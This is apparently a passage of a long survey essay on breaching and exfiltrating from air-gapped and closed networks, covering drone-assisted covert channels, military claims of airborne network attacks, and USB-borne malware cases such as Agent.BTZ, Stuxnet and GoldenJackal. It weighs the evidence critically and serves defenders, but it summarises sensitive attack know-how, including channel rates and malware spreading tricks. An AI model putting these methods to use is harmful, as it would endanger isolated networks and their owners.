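Security cameras are easier to see from outside because many of them face the street. *aIR-Jumper* (Guri, Bykhovsky and Elovici, 2017) used the infrared lamps that give these cameras night vision. People can't see infrared light, but most cameras can record it. Malware on the same network as a security camera can send data out by dimming and brightening the lamps while someone outside films them. The attacker can also send data in by flashing infrared light at the camera, and the malware detects the flashes in the video.

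The attacker could use this channel to control the malware while it runs, sending orders and seeing the results, though only slowly. The lamps took about 50 milliseconds to change brightness, which limits a simple on-off signal to 20 bits a second. With four levels of brightness, each change carries two bits, so the limit rises to 40 bits a second. One infrared light could send 15 bits a second inward, and eight together could send 120.

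The evidence on distance is weaker. The outward range of about 160 metres is calculated from a formula in which range is inversely proportional to the square root of the receiver's electrical noise. Guri and colleagues assumed a noise current of 10^-8 amperes but listed typical values from 10^-6 to 10^-11. The range would be 16 metres at 10^-6 amperes and about 5 kilometres at 10^-11. For the inward direction, the paper gives distances of up to kilometres but does not report measuring them. It relies on earlier studies of other equipment, which it describes as reaching tens to hundreds of metres.

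An attacker who can't see the camera directly could film its light reflected from a wall or the ground. The reflected signal weakens with the fourth power of distance, so doubling the distance leaves a sixteenth of it. Guri and colleagues put the limit at about 30 metres.

They describe an attacker standing in the street and do not report using a drone. A drone could get a better view of a camera high on a building, but it is likely to be noticed if it hovers in front of a security camera. The malware also has to reach the cameras over the network, and usually needs their password. If the cameras are on a different network from the secret files, the attacker cannot use this channel.

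### A laser aimed at an office scanner

*Oops!...I think I scanned a malware* (Nassi, Shamir and Elovici, 2017) describes the most complete drone experiment, which sent a command into a building through a flatbed scanner. The scanner records a page line by line as its sensor moves beneath the glass, so switching a light on and off over the glass during a scan leaves bright and dark stripes in the image. Malware that can open the image can read the stripes as bits.

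The researchers had already put their malware on a computer in a third-floor office, and the malware started a scan at 11 p.m. as planned. A drone hovering 15 metres away saw the scan begin through its camera, then flashed a laser at the scanner to send a command to delete a file. The command, including its start and end markers, was 64 bits long and took 3.2 seconds to send, a rate of 20 bits a second. The malware deleted the file and started another scan, whose light served as a reply.

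A drone's battery lasts long enough for such a short attack, but the message has to be short too. A scan at the default setting lasted about eight seconds, and the malware could read a message only if it filled less than half of the image. That leaves room for about 80 bits, or ten characters including the markers, although a slower scan would hold more. An attacker couldn't send a new program this way in any reasonable time, but could choose when to start something already in the malware, such as encrypting an organisation's files the day before an important presentation. Even ten characters would be an improvement on about half of the tools in ESET's study, which could not receive commands.

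The office also suited the attack because the scanner stood behind a glass wall with its lid partly open, and the infected computer could control it. But the glass filtered out infrared light, so the researchers had to use a visible green laser that a passer-by or late worker might have noticed.

For the paper's longest-distance test, at 900 metres, the researchers used a much more powerful laser on a fixed stand instead of a drone, and watched for the reply through a telescopic camera. They warn that the light source must be steadier as the distance grows, which is difficult on a hovering aircraft. *Hacking air gapped networks by using lasers and drones* (Paganini, 2014) described an earlier version of the work and reported a laser signal from more than a kilometre away. In that account, a drone would film the scanner's reply and might also carry the laser. Only the 15-metre test in the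 later paper shows that a flying drone can send the command.

### Radio signals and their short range

Fast-changing electric currents produce radio waves, so the wires inside a computer act as weak transmitters. In *RAMBO*, Guri (2024) used the connections between the processor and the memory chips as the transmitter. Malware times its memory reads and writes so that the radio noise rises and falls in a pattern, which a nearby receiver records. The signal reached three metres at 1,000 bits a second and seven metres at 100.

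At the faster rate, a 4,096-bit encryption key takes about four seconds to send. That time is realistic only within two metres, where Guri measured no errors. At three metres, between 2% and 4% of the bits arrived wrong, which would mean about 80 to 160 errors in the key. An attacker would then have to repeat the transmission or add error correction, and either would take longer. The slower rate had no errors even at seven metres, but sending the key at that rate takes about 41 seconds.

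*TEMPEST-LoRa* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares older methods. GSMem, which also uses memory, reached 5.5 metres at most. AirHopper turns a video cable into an FM transmitter and reached between 7 and 22 metres, at 100 to 480 bits a second. Both used a mobile phone as the receiver. BitJabber is far faster, at up to 300,000 bits a second, but works only within three metres.

These ranges rarely suit a drone outside a building. RAMBO's seven-metre range would have to cover the distance from the computer to the outer wall, the wall itself, and a safe gap between the wall and the rotors. If the computer were three metres from the wall, the drone would have to hover within four metres of the building, and the wall would probably weaken the signal further. In Guri's tests, the signal was already about 1,000 times weaker relative to background noise at seven metres than at half a metre.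 The drone's own motors and radio links could add interference.

A drone also adds little to a radio attack, because radio waves don't need the clear view it can provide. A receiver in the next office or in a visitor's pocket would be closer and quieter. *SmartAttack* (2025) uses a smartwatch to pick up ultrasound from a computer, so an employee could wear the receiver to the desk.

Heat is even less practical. Guri, Zadov and colleagues list a method called BitWhisper that works at distances of up to 40 centimetres and sends no more than eight bits an hour. Sending a 4,096-bit key would take at least three weeks.

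TEMPEST-LoRa is the main exception to the short range. LoRa is a long-range, low-power radio standard for devices such as environmental sensors and pet trackers. Sun and colleagues sent patterns of black and white pixels through a video cable, which made the cable emit LoRa signals even with the monitor switched off. LoRa sends each symbol as a sweep across many frequencies. The receiver adds up the energy from the whole sweep, so it can detect a signal that would otherwise be lost in noise.

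On an open playground, ordinary LoRa equipment received correct messages up to 87.5 metres from the cable. A software-defined radio, which is a more flexible receiver, extended this to 132 metres at 180 bits a second. These are the farthest distances at which any correct message arrived, so reception there may have been patchy. Each message was only 24 bits long, so sending a 4,096-bit key would take 171 messages.

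The wall test is more relevant to an office. The signal passed through 30 centimetres of concrete to a receiver 15 metres from the computer. It was still at least six times as strong as the weakest signals the receivers had decoded elsewhere, which suggests that the range through the wall was longer than 15 metres. A drone could hover at such distances, although Sun and colleagues did not fly one. A parked car could also carry the receiver and stay much longer. The researchers point out that an attacker might not need to bring a receiver, because other people's LoRa receivers already stand near many buildings and can forward messages over the internet.

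Newer methods do not always reach farther. *SPECTER* (Choi, Jung and Yoon, 2026) describes sending signals by changing how a computer powers its USB devices. In the radio version, the antenna had to be against the USB cable to receive the signal. In another version, an observer or camera watches the light on a USB mouse, which can signal one bit a second. A drone could in principle watch the mouse, but people nearby might notice the mouse losing power or a message on the screen.

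### How much a drone could collect

The amount of data that can be transferred depends on the drone's battery life as well as the transmission rate. The drone survey by Nassi and colleagues lists flight times of up to 38 minutes for commercial models in 2019, and 7 to 13 minutes for the smallest. A half-hour hover is therefore a generous assumption, especially since the drone also has to fly there and back.

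At 1,000 bits a second, a gigabyte (8 billion bits) takes about 93 days to send. At 4,000 bits a second, the fastest rate for a hard-drive light, a drone that hovers for 30 minutes can collect 7.2 million bits, or 0.9 megabytes. Collecting a gigabyte would take more than 1,100 such flights.

Even the half-hour total of 0.9 megabytes is too high, because some of the bits are not data. In one format that Guri, Zadov and colleagues used, every 256 bits of data come with 24 more that mark the start of the message and help the receiver detect errors, which reduces the total to about 0.82 megabytes. With their best video camera, the total before this deduction is 27 kilobytes (kB), enough for a few pages of plain text.

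The table ignores such overheads and assumes that every bit arrives correctly.

| Source of the signal | Distance | Bits a second | 4,096-bit key | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-drive light, seen by a video camera (*LED-it-GO*) | about 20 m at night | 15–120 | 34 s to 4.6 min | 3.4–27 kB |
| Hard-drive light, seen by a light sensor (*LED-it-GO*) | up to several metres | 4,000 | 1 s | 900 kB |
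| Security camera's infrared lamps (*aIR-Jumper*) | 160 m, calculated | 15–40 | 1.7–4.6 min | 3.4–9 kB |
| Video cable, older FM method (AirHopper) | 7–22 m | 100–480 | 9–41 s | 23–108 kB |
| Memory chips, fast setting (*RAMBO*) | 3 m | 1,000 | 4 s | 225 kB |
| Memory chips, slow setting (*RAMBO*) | 7 m | 100 | 41 s | 23 kB |
| Memory chips, older LoRa method (EMLoRa) | 40–137 m | 1.25–14 | 5–55 min | 0.3–3 kB |
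| Video cable, ordinary LoRa receiver (*TEMPEST-LoRa*) | up to 87.5 m | 1,160 | 3.5 s | 261 kB |
| Video cable, software-defined radio (*TEMPEST-LoRa*) | up to 132 m | 180 | 23 s | 41 kB |
| Light on a USB mouse (*SPECTER*) | line of sight | 1 | 68 min | 0.2 kB |

The researchers did not always measure speed and distance in the same test. The hard-drive rates are the clearest example. Sun and colleagues tested the rate of 1,160 bits a second only at distances up to 40 metres.

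These channels therefore suit small secrets. A 128-bit password takes about a second at 120 bits a second, and even SPECTER's mouse light could send 14 such passwords in half an hour. Sets of engineering drawings or a database are too large to send at these speeds. Malware could choose the most valuable files and send them repeatedly so that a drone arriving late would not miss anything.

A stolen key is useful only to an attacker who also has what it protects. The threat is therefore more serious for an organisation that also sends encrypted radio messages. An eavesdropper may have recorded months of these messages without being able to read them, and a single drone flight might provide the key.

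### Attacks on wireless devices near the drone

Some drone attacks need no malware inside the building, because the target has its own radio. The survey by Nassi and colleagues cites studies showing that a drone with a suitable radio can hijack a Bluetooth mouse, get into a wireless office printer, take over a smart bulb or disconnect a person's device from its wireless network. The attacker exploits a flaw in the device or its failure to check who is sending commands. The drone brings the attacker's radio within range while its pilot stays several kilometres away.

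These attacks could affect a closed network, or one that its owner wrongly believes to be air-gapped. If an employee plugs a wireless mouse's radio receiver into an isolated computer, the computer may treat an attacker's clicks as the employee's. A hijacked printer could expose the documents people send to it, and it might let an attacker into the internal network if a cable also connects it to that network.

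The scanner researchers used a smart bulb to send a command to malware on an office network. A phone in a passenger car driving past the office controlled the bulb over Bluetooth, which was possible because the bulb did not require authentication. The bulb's changing brightness produced stripes in the image from a scanner behind a closed curtain, and the malware read the stripes and encrypted a folder. The scanner could detect a brightness change of only 5%, which people in the room might not notice.

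A drone could have carried the phone instead. It would not have needed a view through the window, as the laser did, because the bulb was already in the room. The attacker could take over the bulb without earlier access, but needed malware already on the network to get from the bulb to the computer.

### The "movie-plot threat" objection

Bruce Schneier, an American security expert, called the hard-drive experiment "pretty cool" but not new, and "kind of a movie-plot threat", in his blog post *Jumping Air Gaps with Blinking Lights and Drones* (Schneier on Security, 2017). He uses "movie-plot threat" for dangers so vivid and specific that people prepare for them instead of more likely ones.

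Schneier later added a link to a 2002 paper on the same idea, which one reader described as a way to read network data from the flickering lights on modems and routers. Such attacks usually require infecting the equipment with malware, but these lights follow the data on their own. The method works only if the light happens to reveal the data. Another reader said that eavesdroppers had watched the equipment of an American bank's London branch from a neighbouring building, but offered no evidence.

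Readers of the post raised more practical objections. One thought that an attacker who had put malware on the computer had already succeeded. That is largely true of sabotage, but a spy still has to get the data out, and the known tools that crossed air gaps relied on people carrying USB drives. A light or radio signal could send out a password without waiting for someone to carry the next drive.

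Another reader doubted that anyone careful enough to isolate a computer would put it beside a window with a clear view. This objection is strong against the optical methods but weaker against security cameras, which organisations deliberately point outdoors, and against TEMPEST-LoRa, which works through concrete. A third reader suggested that a drone with a telephoto lens could read the monitor instead. That would often be easier during working hours, but at night the screen may be off or locked, and the malware can also send files that nobody has opened.

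The researchers justify the work partly by noting that malware has already reached air-gapped networks. Guri points out that malware on such a network can still send data to the attacker. The results also help defenders decide how far to keep outsiders from a sensitive computer. Sun and colleagues say that most rules for isolated networks focus on disconnecting the computer and do not require owners to remove other people's wireless devices from the surrounding 100 metres or so. Some of the remedies are very cheap, such as putting tape over the hard-drive light, so even an unlikely attack may be worth preventing.

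Schneier's objection applies more strongly to the drone than to the signals. According to the university's article, a spy could watch the same light through a telescopic lens on the next roof. The lens would be steadier than a drone, make no noise and be able to stay for weeks. A drone has an advantage mainly where the window can't be seen from any building or public ground, and then only for secrets small enough to collect before its battery runs out.

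## What armed forces say about entering closed networks from the air

In most of the drone experiments, researchers had to put malware on the computer before the aircraft could do anything useful. But some military officials claim that an aircraft can send code by radio into an enemy network that has no internet connection, without anyone entering the building.

The best evidence for these claims is a named officer's account of what their own unit did. An official document that gives no source for its information is less direct. Unnamed people quoted by journalists are weaker still, because readers can't judge what they saw or what they had to gain. Nearly all the public claims concern American forces.

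### Suter and the 2007 raid on Syria

On 6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft flew past Syria's Russian-made air-defence radars and destroyed a building that UN inspectors later judged "very likely" to have been a nuclear reactor. ABC News' *Israel used electronic attack in air strike against Syrian mystery target* (2007) cites unnamed people in the American aerospace industry and retired officers, who indicated that Israel had used a technology like Suter, an American system developed by BAE Systems for attacking networks from the air.

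Suter's operators reportedly locate an enemy antenna very precisely and then aim a data stream at it, which can include false targets and misleading messages. They can also see what the enemy's sensors detect, or take over as the network's administrator and point the sensors away from approaching aircraft. According to Aviation Week's *Next Network Invasion Tool*, the US Air Force first demonstrated such a data stream with an EC-130 Compass Call, a crewed transport plane converted for jamming, against the antennas of an air-defence system and its separate missile launchers. Mobile launchers usually need radio links, so their network may be closed but is rarely air-gapped.

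The evidence linking Suter to the raid is weak. The sources described something "like" Suter, and ABC News acknowledged that the mix of electronic methods was unknown. Airforce Technology repeated a claim, also from American sources, that Syria's whole radar network crashed. It considered these sources authoritative because the United States had advised Israel on weaknesses in Syria's defences before and during the strike. But the advisers didn't necessarily know how Israel used their advice.

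Israel did not officially acknowledge the raid until 2018. The International Cyber Law Toolkit's *Operation Orchard/Outside the Box (2007)*, a reference page for lawyers, collects several accounts of the method. In one, Israeli aircraft attacked a radar site near the Turkish border electronically and then hit it with a guided missile. A destroyed radar and heavy jamming could explain much of the failure of Syria's air defences without any malicious code. Suter may have played a part, but nobody with a stated role in the raid has said so publicly.

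ABC News also reported that American forces had at least tested Suter operationally in Iraq and Afghanistan, "most likely" against insurgents' communications. That wording suggests an informed guess. Insurgents' radios would also be a much easier target than a national air-defence network.

### The Army's search for a way into sealed networks

In late November 2012 a US Army directorate for intelligence and information warfare held a classified planning day with about 60 organisations on a programme called the Tactical Electromagnetic Cyber Warfare Demonstrator. According to Defense One's *Army cyber program explores ways to breach sealed networks* (2012), the Army wanted ready-made boxes that could, among other tasks, insert data into sealed networks and extract data from them. Soldiers might then bring a vehicle close to a building instead of getting someone inside. The Army tentatively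 planned a demonstration every three months for two years.

Most of this comes from one unnamed person who spoke to Defense News. Threatpost's report retells the same story, so it isn't independent confirmation. The plan to use both air and ground vehicles is better supported because it appeared in the Army's own invitation to an information day.

Threatpost's version contains the boldest claim, that the programme aimed at "sealed, wired networks". The Pentagon reportedly believed that it could inject code by radio after analysing distortions in the electromagnetic field around the target. Analysing a field is a way to read signals that leak from a cable, as the covert-channel experiments did, but it doesn't explain how anyone would write data onto the cable. The programme was meant to demonstrate techniques, not to supply equipment to troops, and the army was still inviting ideas, so it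 probably had no reliable method at the time.

Giorgio Bertoli, a senior engineer in the same directorate, made a more modest claim on the record. In the U.S. Army's *Army looks to blend cyber, electronic warfare capabilities on battlefield*, he said that the boundary between hacking and electronic warfare had blurred, so that electronic warfare systems could reach the data stream. His argument, which cites the spread of wireless equipment in civilian and military systems, depends on the enemy using radio.

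### The EC-130 demonstrations

Major General Burke Wilson, who commanded the US Air Force's cyber operators, made the most direct statement in September 2015. He told reporters that the Air Force had carried out a series of demonstrations with a modified EC-130 aircraft. Breaking Defense's *Wireless Hacking In Flight* quotes him as saying that the aircraft could "touch a network that in most cases might be closed" and manipulate a target network from the air. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported the same remarks and added that questions remained about how to use the capability.

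Wilson was a named officer speaking about the Air Force's own work, so the demonstrations almost certainly took place. It is much less clear what they achieved, because "touch" could mean anything from getting a reply from a device to controlling it. Wilson did not say which networks were involved, who had built them, or how much the crew knew about them beforehand. In GAO's review, weapons officials complained that testers received information an enemy would not have, and the crew could have had similar help. The reporter, not Wilson, used the term "air-gapped" in the Breaking Defense article.

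The demonstrations are also hard to reconcile with reports that American aircraft had used Suter to break into networks by 2007, because the Air Force was still finding out years later whether a jamming aircraft could do it. Wilson's people may have been trying a different method, or secrecy may have kept them from learning about the earlier one. The early reports may also have been exaggerated.

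Wilson also said that American intelligence agencies concentrated on strategic questions and had too few staff to collect the technical details that would reveal flaws in enemy combat systems. Without those details, an aircraft might have a suitable transmitter but no suitable code to send.

Four years later, the Congressional Research Service's *Convergence of Cyberspace Operations and Electronic Warfare* (2019), a briefing for members of Congress, went a little further. According to a note under a photograph, the EC-130H has in recent years transmitted computer code to wireless devices. The note suggests regular use but gives no source or example.

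Air & Space Forces Magazine followed this up in *Compass Call Appears to Take On New Mission*, but the research service declined to elaborate. The Air Force command responsible for the aircraft refused to discuss the mission because it was classified. That answer implies there was a mission, but the magazine could not establish whether the aircraft was attacking enemies or passing code between friendly forces.

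### Why a radio link provides a way in

The Congressional Research Service says a radio can send data packets to a Wi-Fi network even if the network is closed. For closed networks that use only cables, it describes forces tapping into the connections, which requires someone or something to reach a cable.

Like a drone's control station, a closed network with a radio has to process at least part of whatever it receives before it can check whether the sender is genuine. An outsider can therefore begin an attack from a distance, but the signal has to match the network's frequency and format. The attacker then has to defeat the check on the sender or find a flaw in the software that runs before it. The attacker may need another flaw to make the computer run their code, and that computer must be connected to the one they want to reach.

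A purely wired network has no radio receiver. Its cables pick up traces of passing radio waves, but engineers design data cables to cancel most of this interference. A very strong pulse might cause errors or burn out components, but it would not give an attacker access. To insert a message, the attacker would have to create the right voltages at the right moments on one particular cable inside the building. The public claims therefore mostly concern closed networks that use radio. The Army's interest in sealed, wired networks is the exception, and the evidence for it is some of the most weakly sourced.

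US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, has described using cyber operations to push an enemy from wired networks onto vulnerable wireless ones, according to a document quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine. Bombing a cable junction could have the same effect. If a headquarters has an air-gapped network with a radio backup, either attack might remove its air gap on the first day of a war.

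### How jamming differs from sending code

*Distinguishing Electromagnetic Attack from Offensive Cyberspace Actions* (Olson, Catudal and colleagues, 2024, revised June 2025) offers a way to describe attacks that fall between jamming and hacking. It divides a radio transmission into four layers, any of which an attacker can use. Olson, Catudal and colleagues work at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and wrote the paper as advice to the Army, not as an account of operations.

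| Layer | What it consists of | Example of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Strength of the signal | Drowning out a receiver with noise |
| Waveform | Frequency, shape and timing | Matching short bursts of interference to the enemy's signal |
| Protocol | Rules for exchanging data | Sending a false instruction that disconnects a device from Wi-Fi |
| Message | Content | Sending fake sensor readings or spoken orders |

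Ordinary jamming relies mainly on a radio signal's power and waveform. In a radio-delivered cyber attack, the signal carries a message that the enemy's computer processes. The false Wi-Fi instruction is hard to classify because it cuts a connection, as jamming does, but uses the network's own rules and needs much less power. Olson and colleagues conclude that a sharp dividing line between the two is impractical. Earlier Army attempts to draw one, for example by asking whether code runs on the target, only added complexity. The label still matters to commanders because it can determine who pays for an attack and who may authorise it.

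They suggest asking how an attack reaches its target, how far its effects spread and how much of the outcome is fixed before launch, rather than relying on the label. Jamming usually goes straight to the target, affects little beyond it and has fairly predictable results. A hacker often goes through other people's networks and makes decisions along the way, which makes the outcome harder to predict.

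Geography limits delivery by radio in both cases. High-frequency signals travel roughly in straight lines, so the curve of the Earth eventually blocks them. Over flat ground, an aircraft's maximum range to an antenna at ground level, in kilometres, is about 4.1 times the square root of its height in metres. That is about 370 kilometres for an aircraft at 8,000 metres, but only 41 kilometres for a drone at 100 metres.

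Transmitter power is often the tighter limit. A signal's strength falls with the square of the distance, so a transmitter 100 kilometres away needs 10,000 times the power of one a kilometre away to produce the same signal at the target. An attacker who wants to control the code live must also receive the network's replies, and more transmitter power does not help the aircraft receive a weak signal from a radio built to cover one building. If the aircraft can't receive the replies, the crew has to prepare the whole attack in advance.

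Distance matters much less once the code is inside. Jamming ends when the transmitter stops, but code can remain and spread to any computer the infected one can reach. Olson and colleagues describe this limit as logical rather than geographic, and warn that the effects may reach third parties outside the area of operations. A closed network's isolation would help contain the code, unless someone carried it out on removable media.

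### Plans for uncrewed aircraft

ABC News reported in 2007 that the company L-3 Communications had integrated Suter into American drone operations. More recently, the US Army spent almost a decade on a pod for the Gray Eagle, a large drone. DefenseScoop's *Army projects first unit equipped with new airborne electronic attack platform* describes the pod as an electronic warfare system with "limited cyber" capability and reports that the Army expected to equip the first unit in the 2026 financial year. DefenseScoop later reported that the Army abandoned this approach in 2025.

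The Army now prefers smaller equipment it can spread out. Breaking Defense (2025) quotes Laurence Mixon, a civilian official, on keeping soldiers away from the transmitter, because anyone who transmits becomes a target. Mixon also wanted effects "not so dependent on power, but more on technique". That description could cover code delivered by radio, but it could equally mean cleverer jamming.

Other projects are similarly vague about cyber attack, or leave it out:

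- In February 2026 BAE Systems announced that it had tested an electronic attack pod with the US Air Force. The pod is meant for large drones, although Army Recognition's *BAE Systems unveils scalable electromagnetic warfare capabilities for MALE and HALE drones* (2026) says it flew on a test aircraft representing one. The article describes jamming, not entry into networks.
- The U.S. Army's *Launched Effects Program Accelerates Battlefield Reach* cites a December 2025 directive to put surveillance, electronic warfare and weapons on small, expendable drones. Cyber attack is not on that list.
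- An Air Force research programme called M-FAT comes closest to a self-flying carrier. It would spend about $490 million through 2030, partly on cheap autonomous interceptors with cyber and electronic warfare equipment. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Air Force seeks to blend electronic warfare (EW) and cyber warfare* explains that the targets are the command links of small enemy drones. Such a link is a closed network, but a very small one.

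The EC-130H's direct replacement, the EA-37B, is a converted business jet that still has a crew. The Air Force plans to buy ten. In FlightGlobal's *USAF debuts new EA-37B Compass Call electronic warfare jet in Europe*, BAE describes the aircraft's equipment as a long-range jamming system.

Small drones would have an advantage because they can get close and so need little power. But they are more likely to crash or be shot down, and an enemy who recovered one might find the code and repair the flaw it exploited. Commanders may therefore hesitate to load their best attack code onto an aircraft they expect to lose.

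### Has it worked in war?

American officials now speak fairly openly about using cyber attacks in war, but not about how the attacks reach their targets. After American bombers struck Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, General Dan Caine, the most senior American officer, confirmed that Cyber Command, the military's hacking organisation, had supported the mission. The Record's *US used cyber weapons to disrupt Iranian air defenses during 2025 strikes* (2026) cites several unnamed officials who said that American operators attacked a point on a connected military network, which helped prevent Iran from launching missiles at the aircraft.

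This is stronger evidence of a successful cyber attack on air defences than anything published about Syria. But the officials would not identify the device, and they did not say that the code arrived by radio or from an aircraft. Operators could have entered through the internet, a supplier or a person on site. According to DefenseScoop's *Cyber Command supports strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities* (2025), outside experts stressed that such attacks often depend on access gained well in advance, and that the target can end this access by finding the intruders or fixing the flaw they used.

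The Record also reports officials' claims that cyber operations disrupted air-defence radar and handheld radios during the American raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Jamming can also disrupt both, so an outsider could not tell from the effects which method was used.

General Caine made the clearest public claim in March 2026, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. Nextgov's *How Cyber Command contributed to Operation Epic Fury against Iran* (2026) quotes him as saying that space and cyber operations "effectively disrupted communications and sensor networks". He did not explain how, or distinguish what the space operations did from what the cyber operations did. US Central Command listed the EA-37B among the aircraft it used in the campaign, but Air & Space Forces Magazine could not confirm in *New EA-37B Electronic Attack Planes Spotted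 in UK, Join Iran Fight* that any had flown a mission.

Former insiders disagree about how cyber attacks may have been used against Iran. Breaking Defense's *Here's how cyber could have been used to target Iran* (2026) interviewed seven people with relevant experience, none of whom had inside knowledge of the operation. Some thought air defences were a natural target. One former operator doubted it, because the United States had probably used up much of its access in Iran in 2019, and because the 2025 strikes had already weakened the defences.

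No named official has said publicly that an aircraft sent malicious code by radio into an enemy's closed network in any of these operations. If it has happened, officials have good reason to keep quiet. Secrecy would also hide any failures, so even a full list of the successes officials have hinted at would not show how often the method works.

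## Recorded breaches of isolated networks, and drones that carried attacks

The public record of breaches of isolated networks consists almost entirely of malware that people carried in by hand, mostly without knowing it. This is because the code often stays on the USB drive or the computer, where security companies can find it, analyze it and publish the results, while officials who hint at radio attacks on these networks seldom give outsiders anything to check. A few reports describe drones that carried attacks, but none confirms that a drone got malicious code into an isolated network.

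### Agent.BTZ and Stuxnet

On 24 October 2008, engineers noticed a signal that seemed to come from inside the classified computers of US Central Command, which had no connection to the public internet. The cause was Agent.BTZ, a worm (a program that copies itself between computers). According to Fred Kaplan's book *Dark Territory*, as retold in Quartz's *A 2008 Russian hack on the US was way crazier*, Russian intelligence officers saw that American service members bought computer supplies from kiosks near NATO's headquarters in Kabul, so they stocked the kiosks with infected thumb drives. Eventually somebody bought one and plugged it into a secure computer.

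The official account is less detailed. In 2010 William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, confirmed that a flash drive had put the code onto a Central Command network and said a foreign intelligence agency had probably infected the drive. In 2016 two American agencies blamed Russian intelligence. ESET (2021) notes that some experts still doubt the usual attribution to Turla, a hacking group linked to Russia.

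A former airman named Henkel, quoted in Drudge Retort's *US Air Force Pilots Used Malware-laden USB Drives*, gives some support to the kiosk account. He remembers ordering USB sticks by the hundred from local shops and says enemies began supplying infected ones. But his recollections appeared in 2026, ten years after Kaplan's book, so they may not be fully independent of it. A USB drive is well established as the route, but it is less certain that the drive came from a shop.

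Henkel also describes how pilots prepared for a flight. They wrote part of the plan to a disc, finished it on a classified computer and then put the same disc into the aircraft. Thumb drives later replaced the discs. For a single mission, the same disc or drive could therefore pass from an ordinary computer to a secret network and then to an aircraft.

Agent.BTZ reached hundreds of thousands of Defense Department computers, according to F. E. Warren Air Force Base's *Flash media possible cause of Predator Drone Virus* (2011). The military suspended the use of memory sticks and camera cards on its secret and ordinary networks in 2008, then allowed them again in 2010 for essential missions only. In 2011, the base complained that many people were still plugging in unauthorised devices.

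Stuxnet, which researchers discovered in 2010, shows that code can do damage on an isolated network without any help from outside. Hindustan Times' *Insider threats, network air gaps, secret rooms* explains that the worm travelled on USB drives and used a flaw in Windows to run without anyone opening a file. It targeted one particular industrial control system, and most of the computers it infected were in Iran. Urgent Communications' *USB devices the common denominator in all attacks on air-gapped systems* reports that it destroyed numerous centrifuges at the Natanz uranium enrichment plant, and that many people believe the United States and Israel were behind it.

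The makers of Stuxnet must have known a great deal about the plant beforehand, because a saboteur has to know which machine to damage and how. A spy can manage with less knowledge by sending in a general tool that copies whatever documents it finds, which may help explain why sabotage is so rare among the known cases.

### Seventeen tools, all carried by USB drive

ESET's study of 17 sets of malware is the broadest evidence on how such attacks work. All 17 crossed air gaps on USB drives, attacked only Windows computers, and were designed for some form of spying. Urgent Communications quotes Alexis Dorais-Joncas, who led the research, as saying that USB drives were the only way into an air-gapped network that anyone had observed.

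After a drive crosses the gap, something still has to start the code on it. ESET found three methods. Some tools exploited a flaw in Windows to run the code as soon as someone connected the drive. Others relied on deceiving an employee, for instance with an infected document or a tampered software installer. The rest needed an accomplice on site to start the program. More than three quarters of the tools used malicious shortcut files, or the Windows feature that opens a drive's contents automatically, to get into the first computer or to spread from there.

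Many of the flaws already had a patch when the attackers used them. Isolated computers often miss patches, so old attack code keeps working on them for longer than it would on computers connected to the internet.

ESET found no attack that used a covert channel, such as the blinking lights and stray radio waves in the experiments described earlier. People have alleged such attacks, but nobody has published a case for other experts to examine. ESET concluded that organisations should deal with USB drives before more exotic methods.

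All 17 known tools use USB drives. If they were a random sample of all such tools, another route could still account for up to 16% of the total. At that share, the chance of drawing 17 USB tools in a row would be 0.84^17, or about 5%. But the known tools are not a random sample. ESET knows three of them only from leaked documents, and investigators found the rest because the code turned up somewhere they could look. A USB tool is comparatively easy to find because it leaves copies of itself on every drive and connected computer it passes through.

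ESET's definition also limits what the study can show about drones. ESET counted only malware that communicates across the gap "offline", without a live connection. That excludes a drone that hovers beside a closed network and keeps a radio link open. The study is therefore good evidence about air-gapped networks, but provides almost none about closed networks that use radio.

### GoldenJackal and the tools found since 2021

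In 2024 ESET published its analysis of GoldenJackal, a spying group that had attacked air-gapped computers at a South Asian embassy in Belarus in 2019. The group also repeatedly attacked a government organisation in a European Union country between May 2022 and March 2024. ESET has not linked the group to any state, though one phrase in the code may indicate that its programmers speak Russian.

The embassy attack began on an internet-connected computer that the attackers had already infected. When an employee plugged in a USB drive, malware copied itself onto the drive. Later someone connected the drive to an isolated computer and, ESET believes, opened what looked like an ordinary folder, which started the malware there. The malware then recorded details of that computer on the drive.

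When the employee next plugged the drive into the connected computer, those details went to the attackers' server, which sent back programs chosen for the isolated machine. The employee unknowingly carried the programs to that machine, and this time they ran without anyone clicking on anything. As long as the employee kept using the same drive, the attackers could study each computer before deciding what to do with it.

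ESET never found the program that first copied the malware onto the drives, nor the one that must have copied stolen files from the isolated computer. It inferred their roles from the other components and from a similar tool that the group used elsewhere. It also does not know how the group got into the connected computer.

GoldenJackal built two toolsets to breach air-gapped systems in five years, which ESET considered unusual because such tools take so much effort. The later set used some computers in the victim's network to collect files and others to pass on commands.

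The newest tools work in much the same way. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes a North Korean state group's campaign, which the security company Zscaler discovered in December 2025. One tool uses a removable drive to carry data in both directions between connected and isolated computers. Another helps the malware spread by hiding the files on a drive and replacing them with shortcuts of the same names, so an employee who clicks on what looks like a familiar document starts the malware. Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korea's APT37 Expands Toolkit to Breach Air-Gapped Networks* reports that the campaign used six tools, five of them previously unknown.

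Park analyzed the tools but did not identify an isolated network that they breached. The bait was an Arabic translation of a North Korean newspaper article about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, which suggests that the target was interested in North Korean views but does not show where that person worked. One file that should have held the code for infecting new computers was empty, and Park thinks the attackers filled it later.

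The evidence of an attack on isolated networks is weaker still for SnakeDisk, a USB worm that IBM found in August 2025 and attributes to a group aligned with China. IBM's *Hive0154, también conocido como Mustang Panda, lanza la puerta trasera Toneshell actualizada* explains that the worm runs only on computers with an internet address in Thailand, and suggests that the group may have wanted to reach air-gapped government systems there. But a computer without an internet connection has no public address to check, so the worm must start on connected machines. IBM did not observe any later spread to isolated ones.

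USB malware can also spread between continents by accident. Infosecurity Magazine's *USB Drives Used as Trojan Horses By Camaro Dragon* describes a hospital employee from Europe who lent a USB drive to a colleague at a conference in Asia so that they could share a presentation. The colleague's computer infected the drive, and the employee brought the malware back to the hospital's network. Nothing suggests that the network was isolated or that the attackers had chosen the hospital, but an air gap would not have kept the malware out if the employee had plugged the same drive into a computer behind it.

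### The virus at Creech

American crews at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada fly Predator and Reaper drones abroad. In September 2011 the Air Force found malware on computers there, and two incompatible accounts of the incident followed.

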